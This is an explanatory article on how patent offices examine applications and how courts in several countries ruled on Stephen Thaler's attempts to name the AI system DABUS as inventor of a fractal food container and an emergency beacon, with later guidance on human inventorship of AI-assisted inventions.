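# Patent examination and inventorship disputes as a test of judging machine-generated inventions

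## What a patent examiner checks and what a granted patent asserts

A patent gives its holder the legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention in the territory the patent covers, usually for up to 20 years from the filing date. In return, the applicant publishes a description of the invention, so that others can learn from it and use it freely once the patent expires. National offices and a few regional bodies, such as the European Patent Office (EPO), grant patents. Most large offices employ examiners, technically trained officials who decide whether an application meets the legal conditions.

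Examiners work almost entirely from documents. They read the application, compare it with earlier publications and exchange letters with the applicant's attorney, but they do not build the device or repeat the experiment. They have always had to place some trust in the applicant, and AI now adds to what they must take on trust. People in the field call an invention AI-assisted when both a person and an AI system contributed to it, and AI-generated when an AI system is said to have made it with no human inventor in the traditional sense.

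The best-known invention attributed to AI is a food container. In October 2018 Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, applied in Britain and at the EPO for patents on a container with a fractal wall. He said that DABUS, a machine he had built, had devised it on its own. That statement led to years of litigation, but the container is simple enough to show how examination works.

### From filing to decision

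A patent application has two main parts. The description explains the invention, usually with drawings. The claims are numbered sentences that define what the patent would protect, and examiners spend most of their effort on them.

Claim 1 of Thaler's US application, *Food Container*, covers a food or drink container with a generally cylindrical wall of uniform thickness, a top and a base. The wall has a fractal profile, meaning a pattern that repeats at smaller scales, and each pit on one side of the wall forms a bulge on the other. Several containers can lock together, bulge into pit, and the wall is flexible, which lets a user pull them apart. A container that lacks any one of these features falls outside the wording of claim 1. Later claims add details, such as the wall in claim 9, which is made from a flexible food product. The description lists pasta, dough and licorice as examples.

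According to the EPO's *European Patent Guide*, the office's procedure begins with a formalities examination and a mandatory search. The examination covers matters such as complete papers and a named inventor. The search covers the prior art, which is everything made public before the filing date. The EPO's record for the container, *Food Container* (2019), lists two earlier documents: a 1998 US patent to Kazuhiro Sato and others, coded X, and a 2001 German application by Josef Eichmann, coded I. The EPO's guidelines, under *9.2 Categories of documents (X, Y, P, A, D, etc.)*, reserve X for a document that by itself defeats a claim's novelty or inventive step. The code I marks a document that by itself counts against inventive step.

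A search report of this kind is a non-binding warning. The applicant can withdraw the application before the office publishes it. At the EPO, an applicant has six months after the report's publication to request substantive examination, in which examiners judge the invention itself. Publication also lets competitors submit evidence that the examiners missed. The EPO explains to newcomers that someone who has invented only a new thermostat for an electric kettle should not get exclusive rights over all electric kettles.

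The American procedure puts the same work in a slightly different order. *2103 Patent Examination Process* (2022), part of the manual for examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office, has them start by working out what the applicant claims. They give the words their broadest reasonable interpretation in light of the description, but may not read into a claim a feature that appears only in the description. Next they search, then test each claim against every legal requirement. They should put all their objections into the first "office action", the letter that sets out why a claim fails, and suggest how to overcome them where they can.

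The broad reading can hurt an applicant. Thaler concedes in his description that no practical wall is a pure fractal and that a pattern over two or more size scales may be enough. An examiner who reads "fractal" that loosely will find more existing containers that fit the word, perhaps including some whose designers never thought about fractals.

An applicant who receives objections can argue back or amend the claims, but cannot add technical content that the original filing lacked. The container's US application includes a wide and a narrow version of the same idea. Its summary describes any food or drink container whose wall has a substantially uniform thickness and a fractal profile of pits and bulges. Claim 1 adds the cylinder, the top and base, the flexibility and the interlocking. A typical amendment narrows a claim in the same way, whatever the reason for the narrower text here. Each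 added feature reduces what the patent would cover, and with it the number of earlier documents that can defeat the claim.

The exchange between examiner and applicant can go on for years. In *BL O/623/17* (2017), a decision of the UK Intellectual Property Office, the company Munchkin was still seeking a patent on a spillproof container more than five years after filing. The examiner had maintained through several rounds of amendment that the claims were not new, and the dispute went to a hearing officer. More often, the examiner eventually allows the application or the applicant gives up.

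### The checks, applied to one container

A claim lacks novelty if a single earlier disclosure contains every element of it. An old bottle with a flexible, interlocking wall would not defeat claim 1 if its wall had no fractal profile, and neither would a fractal vase that could not interlock. The examiner may not combine the two when assessing novelty. The examiner can consider only what the search found, and so would miss a container that a small firm sold for years without leaving a findable record, even though it is legally prior art.

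Two offices can form different first views of the same invention, depending on their searches. The Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind Thaler's applications, reports that the UK office found the container new, non-obvious and useful in a preliminary examination of substance. The EPO's searcher, working on an application filed the same day, gave one document an X. The two results may be compatible, since an X can apply to some claims and not others, and neither view was final. Still, someone who read only the UK file would think the container more original than someone who read only the EPO file.

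An examiner refuses a claim as obvious if it differs from the prior art but a skilled person would have reached it from that art. Europe calls the requirement of non-obviousness an "inventive step". The skilled person is a legal fiction representing an ordinary practitioner of the field. For the container, that might be a packaging designer who knows the usual materials and ways of forming them. The examiner lists the differences between the claim and the prior art, then judges whether this designer would have found the invention obvious.

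Thaler's international application, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Food Container and Devices and Methods for Attracting Enhanced Attention* (2020), describes the container in Eichmann's German application as one for food or drinks whose cylindrical walls interlock with those of its neighbours, so interlocking was already known. If the remaining difference is the fractal profile, the examiner has to decide whether a packaging designer who knew Eichmann's container would have thought of giving the wall that shape. The examiner works this out from documents, without having to consult a real designer, and must avoid hindsight despite having read the answer in the application.

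The file also does not show how the inventor arrived at the idea. It would look much the same whether Thaler recognised one good shape among thousands of useless ones or DABUS produced it at the first attempt. In *T 0528/25* (2026), a later decision on the container, an EPO Board of Appeal quoted with approval an earlier ruling that how an invention was made "apparently plays no role" in the European system.

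Enablement requires the description to let a skilled person make and use the claimed invention without undue experimentation. Europe calls this requirement sufficiency of disclosure. The USPTO notes that complicated experiments are acceptable if people in the field routinely do them. Thaler's description omits specific materials and typical volumes as common knowledge, and its drawings are not to scale. These gaps probably wouldn't stop a packaging designer from making the invention, since a designer already knows how to form a thin flexible wall and can see its rough shape in the drawings.

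The description also states that the fractal surface gives a better grip than a smooth one, and that its larger area can help to heat or cool the contents. The drawings cannot show either benefit, and the description reports no test of them. The cooling claim would not be hard to test by filling a smooth can and a fractal can with warm water, putting both in a refrigerator and taking their temperatures every few minutes. Ordinary examination does not require anyone to run such a test.

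Under US law, claim 1 could meet the usefulness requirement even if the promises were wrong. An invention needs only one real practical use, and a container that holds soup is useful however slowly the soup cools. Claim 1 does not mention grip or heat. A patent number on a can therefore does not show that an official confirmed its cooling properties, because the official was not asked to check them.

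American law also requires an application to disclose the best way of carrying out the invention, if the inventor knew of one when filing. The USPTO concedes that examiners, who work from documents, do not usually find failures to disclose it, because the record seldom contains evidence of what the inventor knew but held back.

The last check is of the designation of inventor, the formal statement of who made the invention. In the United States, an inventor is someone who contributed to conception, which means forming in the mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. An examiner cannot observe conception and relies on the form. The EPO's rules expressly exempt it from verifying the designation's accuracy, but the form must clearly identify a person with legal capacity.

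British practice is much the same. Stuart Baran, counsel for the patent office, told the UK Supreme Court in Thaler's case that the office would not have objected if Thaler had named himself as the inventor. "We don't check the electoral roll," he said, in a passage that the High Court of Justice quoted in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). Lord Kitchin, who gave the Supreme Court's judgment, pointed out that the office and the courts had assumed Thaler's account to be true, and that nobody had investigated whether DABUS created the container.

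### Offices that register without examining

Some patent offices, unlike those described so far, do not examine substance. Under South Africa's *Patent Regulations, 1978*, the registrar examines a complete application "to ensure that it complies with the prescribed formalities". The applicant has three months, extendable on request, to correct defects. No official searches the prior art or considers whether the invention is obvious.

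South Africa granted a patent on Thaler's container in July 2021, with DABUS as the named inventor. Managing IP's *DABUS* reported it as a world first and pointed out that the South African office does not examine patents. The Artificial Inventor Project replies, in effect, that the inventor's name is itself a formality, and that the office does check formalities. That is a fair point about the name, but it does not support the container's novelty, which no South African official had assessed. Germany has also registered the invention as a utility model, a shorter-lived right that its office grants without examining novelty or inventive step.

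A patent office that only registers applications is cheap to run, but it leaves others to challenge patents that may be invalid. In South Africa, they have to go to court after the grant, and critics whom Mondaq cites say the cost deters individuals and small businesses. The consequences are most serious for medicines, where a weak patent can keep prices up.

South Africa has planned for some time to change this. AIPPI's *Upcoming Patents Bill and Design Amendment Bill to Bring Significant Changes* describes a phased move to substantive search and examination, starting in technical fields where the office has enough examiners or where public policy calls for it. Parliament had not amended the Patents Act as of July 2026, a delay Candice Sehoma complained about in allAfrica's *South Africa Govt's Delay in Intellectual Property Reform* (2026).

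Patented inventions have therefore received very different amounts of scrutiny. Two certificates for the same container could look equally official even if one patent office granted its patent after years of argument over prior art and the other checked only that the paperwork was in order.

### What the grant means in law

A granted patent gives its owner the right to exclude others from using the invention, but does not give the owner permission to use it. If Thaler held a valid patent on the container, he could sue a rival who sold it, but he might be unable to sell it himself if someone else held an older patent on interlocking cans or the material failed food-safety rules.

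In the United States, a granted patent is also "presumed valid", claim by claim, under the statute *§ 282. Presumption of validity; defenses*, which places the burden of proving otherwise on the challenger. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Microsoft Corp. v. i4i Ltd. Partnership* (2011), Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion, which Leagle reproduces, requires the challenger to present "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than the "more likely than not" of most civil cases.

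This gives the patent owner the benefit of the doubt twice. USPTO examiners may reject a claim only after establishing a prima facie case against it, meaning one that stands unless the applicant answers it. If the examiner's search misses the decisive document and there is no other ground for refusal, the patent issues. Courts then presume the same claim valid. One reason for this is that a patent would be a weak right if its owner had to prove validity from scratch in every lawsuit. But courts can end up treating a patent as more certainly valid than its examiner thought it was, particularly as examiners have few hours for each case and are known to make mistakes.

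Anyone can ask the EPO to revoke a granted patent by filing an opposition within nine months of the grant's publication, according to the EPO's *General Part*. Competitors have a motive to do so, and sometimes have laboratory data that the examiner never had, but if nobody opposes a patent, any errors in it remain.

A patent grant has a fairly modest factual basis. An official compared the claims with the documents that a search produced, read the description as a hypothetical practitioner would, accepted a form naming the inventor, and found no sufficient reason to refuse. The official did not establish that the invention works well or that its science is sound. Companies still invest based on such decisions, and courts defer to them, in fields that no single examiner could master. When a machine has done part of the inventing, even the applicant may be unable to explain why the result works.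 How can an institution vouch for something it has not reproduced and may not fully understand?

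## The DABUS cases: can a machine be named as inventor?

Patent offices normally take an applicant's word for who the inventor is. Stephen Thaler raised a legal question by naming a machine, DABUS. Since 2019, officials or judges in more than a dozen jurisdictions have ruled on his applications, and nearly all of them have refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. Several then faced the question of whether Thaler could be the legal inventor of a container that he insisted he had not invented. That question affects far more applicants, since most people who use AI would rather name themselves as inventors.

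### What Thaler says DABUS did

Thaler has described DABUS as "a collection of source code or programming and a software program", according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). He classes it as a "Creativity Machine", his term for a type of connectionist AI, which is made of networks of simple linked units. The letters stand for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Science" in the American judgment, but the Swiss judgment gives the last word as "Sentience".

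Thaler's account of how DABUS invented comes from a statement he filed with the British applications, which the High Court of Justice reproduced in 2025. He said that DABUS had received training only in general knowledge of the field, and that he had not built it to solve a particular problem or given it data chosen for this invention. According to him, DABUS then conceived the invention independently and identified it as "novel and salient". He needed that last claim to rule himself out as inventor, because he conceded in the same statement that a person might qualify as an inventor by recognising a machine's output as inventive.

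The second invention, the "Neural Flame", is a beacon for attracting attention in an emergency. It pulses about four times a second, in a pattern with a fractal dimension of about one-half. Fractal dimension here measures how the flashes bunch together and leave gaps over different lengths of time. According to The Artificial Inventor Project's abstract, the pattern triggers "anomaly-detection filters" in people or machines, so that the light stands out from others nearby. The courts treated the container and the beacon alike because the dispute did not concern the technology.

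### A favourable report before the machine's name

The Project says it began in Britain because the patent office there can examine an application's substance before settling formalities such as inventorship. It says Thaler named DABUS as the inventor only after the favourable preliminary report, which covered both the beacon and the container. This order suited a test case because it left the inventor's name as the obvious obstacle to a grant.

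The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) supports the dates. Lord Kitchin recounts that Thaler filed the two applications in October and November 2018 and named DABUS on 23 July 2019. But Thaler had stated on the first forms that he was not an inventor, and the office had told him in November 2018 that he would have to say who was. Officials therefore knew early on that a name was missing, even if they did not expect it to be a machine's. Lord Kitchin's chronology also leaves out the favourable report. He accepted that the inventions were new and not obvious only "for present purposes", so his judgment does not confirm that they deserved patents.

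Thaler had more trouble explaining how he had acquired the rights. At the European Patent Office, he first claimed them as DABUS's employer and nine days later as its successor in title, as the office's *Designation of inventor/DABUS II* (2021) records. In the United States, he made the inventor's sworn statement on the machine's behalf and filed a document that purported to assign its rights to him. In September 2019, he combined both inventions in one international application, which his side eventually took to 18 jurisdictions.

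### The American refusal

Judge Leonard Stark, who wrote the Federal Circuit's opinion, based it on the word "individual" in the Patent Act. Since 2011 the Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. It does not define "individual", but the U.S. Supreme Court had held, in a case about another statute, that the word means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. Stark declined to discuss the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems, which he called "metaphysical matters".

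Stark found no such indication. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", not "itself", and requires inventors to declare that they believe they are the original inventor. The court left open whether an AI system can hold beliefs, but it saw no evidence that DABUS could and noted that Thaler had made the declaration himself.

Thaler replied that, under the Act, "whoever invents" something new and useful may obtain a patent, and "whoever" can include companies. Stark answered that the same sentence makes the patent subject to the Act's other conditions, including its definition of an inventor. Thaler also relied on the rule that the way someone made an invention does not defeat its patentability. That rule is in the section on obviousness and means that an invention found through routine testing can still be non-obvious. Stark held that it does not override a provision about who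 may be an inventor.

The court left open whether people who invent with the help of AI can obtain patents. The USPTO has since used this ruling as a basis for guidance on that question. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023.

### Britain and the ownership argument

The UK Supreme Court reached the same result that December through different reasoning. The Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, which on its own might describe a machine. Lord Kitchin read the phrase together with the rules on who may receive a patent. A patent can go to the inventor, to someone who was already entitled to the invention when the inventor made it, such as an employer, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". Because each of these options depends on an inventor who can hold rights, he concluded that an inventor must be a natural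 person.

Thaler argued that he could claim the patents on DABUS's inventions because he owned the machine. He relied on accession, the old property doctrine under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. The Project gives modern examples, such as a painting made by someone's 3D printer or bitcoin produced by someone's mining system. Thaler argued that the inventions likewise belonged to him, since he had designed DABUS to make them. He added that he had been the first person to possess them.

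Lord Kitchin found two faults in the accession argument. DABUS was not an inventor, so Thaler had no inventor from whom to derive title. Accession also concerns a new physical thing produced by an existing one, whereas DABUS had, on Thaler's account, produced concepts, and the judge saw "no principled basis" for extending the doctrine to them. The distinction has some practical force. Someone has to feed and control a calf, so the law needs to settle who owns it, but a container design can stay free for everyone to use. Thaler wanted a right to stop others from using the design, and that right exists only where patent law grants it.

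Lord Justice Birss, dissenting in the Court of Appeal in 2021, would have let the applications proceed. He agreed that a machine cannot be an inventor, but thought that Thaler had met the Act's requirements by honestly stating what he believed, and that the office should not have treated the applications as withdrawn. ITPro's *AI cannot be the inventor of patents, UK court rules* reports his remark that the problem would not have arisen if Thaler "was not such an obsessive" and had named himself.

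The Supreme Court disagreed with Birss, holding that officials need not investigate a plausible statement of inventorship but can object to one that is defective on its face. Thaler's statement was defective because it did not name a person as inventor, not because it named the wrong one. Under the Act, an application with that defect counts as withdrawn.

### The European Patent Office's first decision

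Two years earlier, the Legal Board of Appeal of the European Patent Office (EPO) had refused to accept DABUS as an inventor in *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), which concerned the container. Its decision on the beacon, dated the same day, gives almost identical reasons. The board took "inventor" in its dictionary sense of a person who invents. It found support in the European Patent Convention, the treaty under which the EPO grants patents. The Convention gives the right to a patent to the inventor or a successor, and only someone with legal capacity can hold a right. The designation exists mainly to protect the inventor's rights and to help with claims for compensation, and neither purpose applies to a machine.

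Thaler's fallback was to name no inventor. The board agreed that the duty to name one arguably falls away when there is no human inventor. But an applicant who is not the inventor must still say where his right came from, and Thaler could point only to having created and owned the machine. That did not make him its successor in title, because a successor takes over a right that someone else held, and DABUS had never held one. Thaler had acknowledged this himself when he wrote that machines "cannot own property".

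The board recognised that the Convention may therefore permit a patent on an AI-generated invention and yet give nobody the right to it. It thought lawmakers should decide whether this was a real problem. It also doubted that the rules treated applicants like Thaler unfairly, because it knew of no case law that would stop the user or owner of a device from naming himself as the inventor.

### South Africa, Australia, Japan and the pending cases

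South Africa remains the only country to have granted a patent with DABUS as the inventor, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Thaler mentioned the grant to the Federal Circuit, which replied that the South African office had not been interpreting the American statute. The South African registrar checks formalities and does not write judgments, so the grant gave foreign courts no argument to adopt.

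A week after the South African grant, Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia held that an AI system could be an inventor and that its owner had the clearest claim to the patent. He treated "inventor" as a noun like "dishwasher", which can mean a person or a machine. An enlarged bench of the same court reversed him in April 2022. It read the rules on who may receive a patent as requiring a human inventor, from whom anyone else's title must come. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal that November.

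Japan's Intellectual Property High Court ruled against Thaler on 30 January 2025, also reasoning from the ownership of rights. The Japanese Patent Act gives the right to a patent to the natural person who made the invention and provides no way for anyone to acquire such a right in a machine's invention. The judges left the legislature to decide whether to change this.

The Project gives the following position for the undecided cases as of 6 March 2026.

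| Jurisdiction | Position |
|---|---|
| Canada | The Commissioner of Patents rejected the application; appeal pending |
| China | The patent office rejected it; case before the Beijing Intellectual Property Court |
| South Korea | The Seoul High Court ruled against Thaler in May 2024; appeal pending |
| New Zealand | The High Court ruled against Thaler in March 2023; he has leave to appeal |
| Brazil | The patent office rejected it; appeal pending |
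| India | Awaiting first examination |
| Singapore | Awaiting first examination |

The Project also lists Germany and Switzerland, with South Africa, as places that have granted the applications. This overstates the German and Swiss results. Germany has registered a utility model, but the patent application has gone back to the office for examination. The Swiss court likewise told the Swiss office to resume its examination and did not order it to grant a patent.

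### Germany and Switzerland look for a human cause

Thaler's most useful victories came from two courts that also refused to call DABUS an inventor. He gave the German courts four options for naming the inventor. The first named DABUS, care of Thaler, and the second named no one. The third named Thaler but added a note to the description that DABUS had created the invention. The fourth named Thaler as the person who had prompted DABUS to generate it. The Bundesgerichtshof (2024), Germany's highest civil court, accepted only the fourth.

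German law sets a fairly low threshold for an inventor's contribution, which need not be inventive on its own. Courts disregard only contributions that did not influence the overall success or that were made on another person's instructions. The Bundesgerichtshof concluded that a person who significantly influenced the result can be the inventor, even if the applicant thinks that an AI system made the main contribution. It did not settle what kind of influence is enough. The possibilities it mentioned include making or owning the system, specially programming or training it, starting the search, and selecting among the results.

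The judges were confident that applicants would always be able to find such a person. They wrote that, given the current state of science, no system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. This standard requires very little human involvement, and Thaler would meet it by his own account, since he says he built and trained DABUS. The judges relied on legal literature from 2019 to 2023 and did not examine the machine.

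The wording determined which version succeeded. A note that DABUS had created the invention left it unclear whether Thaler was describing a tool or withdrawing the name he had given on the form. By saying that he had prompted DABUS, he presented it as a tool he had used. The court considered this addition legally irrelevant and harmless.

The court required a significant influence from the inventor, and it left open whether the use of AI could ever prevent an invention from involving an inventive step. The Project goes further than the decision on both points when it summarizes it as saying that a German inventor "need only cause an invention to be made" and that AI-generated inventions are patentable.

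The Swiss judges came closest to investigating the facts. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2025), Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court, held a hearing in October 2024 and then had Thaler file more evidence about how DABUS came to make the invention. He cited a paper of his own and maintained that DABUS had made the invention without anyone setting it a problem. The Swiss patent office replied that this was technically impossible and doubted the paper's scientific basis, but it did not say what human input would have been necessary. The court found Thaler's claim questionable but did not decide whether it was true.

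The court could do so because it was undisputed that Thaler had helped supply data to DABUS and train it, and that he had passed the result to his patent attorneys. The court inferred from this last step that he had recognised the container as a patentable invention, and most of the legal writers it consulted regard such recognition as decisive. Together, his contributions made him an inventor, although the court indicated that merely investing in the system would not have been enough.

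The inference that Thaler recognised the invention is weak, because he had said for years that the machine did the recognising, and people sometimes send a document to a lawyer to find out whether it contains an invention. The Federal Administrative Court's press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), states the rule more firmly than the judgment does. Under that rule, a person counts as the inventor if they contribute substantially to the AI process, recognise the outcome as a patentable invention and apply for protection. Thaler had wanted DABUS named as inventor or, failing that, nobody. He won only his third choice, so the court charged him five-sixths of the costs.

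### When the form and the addendum disagree

In Britain, Lord Kitchin said the case might well have ended differently if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool". Thaler tried to act on this remark two days after the judgment by filing a form that named himself as inventor. The form was for a divisional application, which is split off from an earlier application and keeps its date. He attached an addendum stating that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria".

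In September 2025, the High Court ruled against Thaler. Michael Tappin KC, sitting as a deputy judge, accepted that Thaler's belief might have changed, so he looked only at the papers of 22 December 2023, in which the addendum contradicted the form. This ground is narrower than the one IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) describes, which is that Thaler could not change his story. When Tappin refused permission to appeal that November, he confirmed that he had left open whether officials may rely on what an applicant said in related applications. Thaler also lost a separate argument about whether he had filed the divisional in time. According to the Project, the Court of Appeal has since turned him down too.

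The European Patent Office refused a similar attempt on 5 February in *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026). The board accepted that a person who made a causal contribution to an invention developed with AI can in principle be its inventor. It declined to say what contribution is sufficient, because Thaler's papers did not clearly name him. The first version of these papers combined a form in his own name with much the same addendum as in Britain. In the next two, he wrote that he had "caused" DABUS to "conceive" the invention. The board objected that he was still crediting the machine with conceiving the invention and identifying its novelty, which is the core of an inventor's work.

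Thaler then offered the German sentence that the Bundesgerichtshof had approved, but it failed because he wrote it on the EPO's form. That form is for applicants who are not the inventor, or not the only one, so the extra words left it unclear whether DABUS was also an inventor. On the German form, he had also stated that the inventor was the applicant. His fifth version gave only his name, with no addendum, but he filed it less than four weeks before the hearing, and the board rejected it as too late. In 2024 the chairman of the examining division had twice invited him to file another version, and he had declined.

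### The case for candour

Thaler could have avoided most of this by writing his own name in 2018, which the British office would have accepted. Thaler and Ryan Abbott, a law professor who argued his case in Britain and the United States, say he named DABUS to be honest. A false statement about inventorship can be a crime in some countries, including the United States. They argue that taking credit for a machine's work is unfair to people who really invent, and that the public has a right to know how an invention arose. They think a rule that allows only human names pushes applicants to name a human and conceal the machine's role. They add that owners who cannot patent AI output may keep it secret.

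The EPO's Legal Board of Appeal found that European law gives the public no right to learn how an invention arose. Inventors can even have the office leave their names out of the publication. An applicant who wants to explain a machine's role may do so in the description. The Federal Circuit called Thaler's policy arguments speculative and without basis in the statute. The German judges saw no conflict with honesty, because if the law treats a person who significantly influenced the result as the inventor, an applicant who names that person is telling the truth, however much the machine did.

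The German answer works only where the legal test is that loose. An American applicant who believes he conceived nothing cannot truthfully swear that he is the inventor. Thaler's lawyers also complained to the EPO in 2026, fairly, that applicants had no precedent for how to admit a machine's involvement without risking the human's designation as inventor. The board replied that, given the guidance in the 2021 decision, Thaler could reasonably have filed his name alone, with no addendum, while the application was still before the examining division. That would have resolved the contradiction by dropping the admission, so the safest course for applicants under these decisions is to leave the AI out of the filing.

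### Two tests on the same facts

No court has established what DABUS did. The American patent office did not challenge Thaler's account for the purposes of the litigation, and the British courts assumed it was true. The EPO's Legal Board of Appeal declined in 2021 to consider whether an AI system can invent without human direction. The Swiss court asked for evidence and then decided the case without settling what DABUS did. The DABUS cases are therefore a good guide to how judges read patent statutes, but they provide almost no evidence that a machine invented something on its own.

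The courts have not doubted that Thaler owned and trained DABUS and gave its output to his attorneys. Under the conception test, none of this makes him an inventor. Training a machine in general knowledge does not give the trainer a definite idea of a fractal-walled container, and the idea was complete by the time Thaler read the output. He told the Federal Circuit that he had not contributed to conception. The court did not have to apply the test, because he had named no human, but on his own account the container has no inventor under American law.

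British law is close to this, since the inventor is the natural person who came up with the inventive concept. In his draft grounds of appeal in November 2025, Thaler proposed that the inventor is whoever caused a new thing to be made. The deputy judge thought this argument had no real prospect of success, though he could not recall anyone having argued the point before him.

If a causal contribution is enough, Thaler is an inventor on the same facts. The Swiss court said so explicitly. The German court was more cautious. It accepted the form naming Thaler as inventor, but added that nobody could check during the application procedure whether he was right to call himself that.

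Suppose a stranger had bought DABUS, switched it on and sent the first result to a lawyer. The stranger would have conceived no more of the invention than Thaler did. But under a causal test, the stranger might have a claim to inventorship for starting the search, Thaler for building and training the machine, and the lawyer for noticing that the result was an invention. The Swiss court found legal writers divided over which of these roles should count. A strict conception test can leave a useful invention with no inventor. Under a causal test, the same invention can have several, and the patent may name someone who never had the idea.

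## How patent offices decide whether a person made the invention

When people who used AI in their research name themselves as inventors, the legal question is how much of the invention must be theirs. The US patent office adopted two different tests for this in less than two years. Examiners elsewhere mostly don't raise the question, although South Korea's office now tells applicants when they may have to prove a human contribution.

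### The American test of 2024

*Thaler v. Vidal* held that a machine cannot be an inventor but did not decide what happens when a person invents with a machine's help. For those cases, the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) adopts a test that courts use when human colleagues disagree about who invented something.

The US test for joint inventorship has three parts, known as the Pannu factors after *Pannu v. Iolab Corp.*, a 1998 Federal Circuit decision. A joint inventor must contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or to its reduction to practice (making it work). The contribution must not be insignificant compared with the whole invention. The person must also do more than explain well-known ideas to the real inventors. Someone who fails any one of these requirements is not a joint inventor.

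The mention of reduction to practice is a little misleading, because carrying out another person's idea, however skilfully, does not make anyone an inventor. The phrase is included for unpredictable fields such as chemistry, where an inventor may have only a hope that an idea will work until the experiment succeeds, so that conception and reduction to practice happen together.

The Pannu factors normally apply to two or more people, and the office extended them to one person working with an AI system. It accepted that a system might do things that would make a human an inventor, but gave the system no credit for them. The person did not have to supply the whole idea, since no joint inventor has to, but did have to contribute significantly to every claim. If the system alone had come up with what a claim covered, an examiner who found out was supposed to reject that claim.

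The office conceded that there was no bright line and offered five principles instead:

- Using AI does not cost a person inventorship.
- Posing a problem to a system is not enough, though a prompt built to draw out a particular solution might be.
- Recognising a good output is not necessarily enough, especially if anyone in the field could see its value. Changing the output significantly may be, and so, in some situations, may a successful experiment with it.
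- Someone who builds or trains a system for a specific problem can be an inventor of what it produces.
- Merely owning or overseeing the system does not count.

The office also published two worked examples, which the law firm WilmerHale (2024) describes as a transaxle for a remote-controlled car and a compound for treating cancer. Comments from the profession had shown little agreement, and the office cited two differing views without adopting either. The American Intellectual Property Law Association thought that the core ideas would still come from humans even if the law treated AI as a person. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, thought that AI could already make patentable contributions while the human only pointed it at a problem.

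### The replacement of November 2025

On 28 November 2025 the office withdrew all of this. The *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), signed by USPTO director John Squires, explains that the Pannu factors are for deciding which of several people are joint inventors. An AI system is not a person, so the question of joint inventorship doesn't arise when one person works with AI. The factors still apply when several people work on an invention, whether or not they use AI.

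A lone inventor must now meet the ordinary conception test. The person must have had "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", in the words of an earlier court decision, not just a goal or a research plan. The idea has to cover every element of the claim and be clear enough that someone of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. The person must be able to describe it precisely, because otherwise nobody could later prove that they had it. The office compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. AI systems may "provide services and generate ideas" without becoming co-inventors, just as books and knowledgeable colleagues always could.

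It is hard to say whether this test is easier to pass than the earlier one. It appears stricter, because a lone inventor must now have conceived the whole idea, whereas a significant share used to be enough. But the comparison with tools may make it easier to pass. If a model's suggestion is like a line in a textbook, a person who adopts it may well end up with a complete idea in mind.

That approach works as long as the model supplies only pieces of the invention. If the model supplies the entire invention, the person who reads the output has a definite idea of it, but so does anyone who reads a finished patent. When the inventor is human, someone else who learns of the invention and appreciates it has not conceived it, as the USPTO noted in 2024, citing a Federal Circuit case. Squires did not say whether the same rule holds when the idea came from a machine, and the hardest cases will depend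 on the answer.

The new notice is two pages long, compared with nine for the old one, and has no worked examples. The office warned in 2024 that its guidance did not have the force of law, so a court could disagree with either version. Brooks Kushman (2026), another law firm, still treated the November notice as current in July 2026.

### What an American examiner does

Examination procedure changed less than the inventorship test. Under both the 2024 and 2025 guidance, the office presumes that the named inventors are the actual inventors, and examiners are to reject every claim in an application that names an AI system as an inventor. In 2024 the office also told examiners to evaluate the file and any outside evidence carefully, and to reject a claim if no named person had contributed significantly to it. The 2025 notice does not repeat that instruction, although examiners can still reject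 an application for naming the wrong inventors.

The USPTO applies the same approach to applications first filed abroad. Applicants who file first in another country can usually keep that filing date in the United States by claiming priority from the earlier application. The office will not accept the claim if the foreign application names an AI tool as the sole inventor. If the foreign application names both a person and an AI tool, the applicant must list only the person on the American form.

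*Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) describes the case of Henry Perritt, who asked ChatGPT in November 2024 to design an AI system that would find products infringing a patent. He drafted the whole description with AI assistance and filed it with a declaration explaining how he had used the tool. In March 2025 the examiner issued a final rejection for obviousness and for a type of subject matter that patents do not cover, but raised no objection about inventorship.

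Shchetynin and his co-authors suggest that the examiner may have found Perritt's contribution sufficient, or that the office was already rethinking its policy under the new administration. A more mundane explanation is that the examiner applied the usual presumption and had enough other grounds to refuse. One rejected application isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it shows that an applicant could be open about using AI without drawing an inventorship objection.

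### What other offices ask

The European Patent Office checks only whether the inventor's designation is formally complete. If the inventor's name or place of residence, or the applicant's signature, is missing, the office sets a deadline for supplying it and refuses the application if the applicant misses that deadline. Its examiners don't assess what the named person contributed, and anyone who disputes that contribution has to go to court.

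According to Shchetynin and colleagues, inventorship in Japan depends on what each person contributed to the invention as set out in the description and drawings, while in the United States it depends only on contributions to the claims. An American applicant could therefore claim the parts that a person devised and leave the machine's ideas in the description, but doing so would make less difference in Japan. Shchetynin and colleagues also list Japan among the places that require a significant human contribution, but the Japanese inventorship guidelines they cite date from 2015, before people used chatbots to draft patent claims.

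China's regulations define an inventor as a person who made a creative contribution to the substantive features of the invention, which excludes people who only organised the work or provided facilities. China's current examination guidelines require applicants to name individuals as inventors and do not allow them to name an AI system. Like the EPO's rules, these mainly affect applicants who choose to name a machine.

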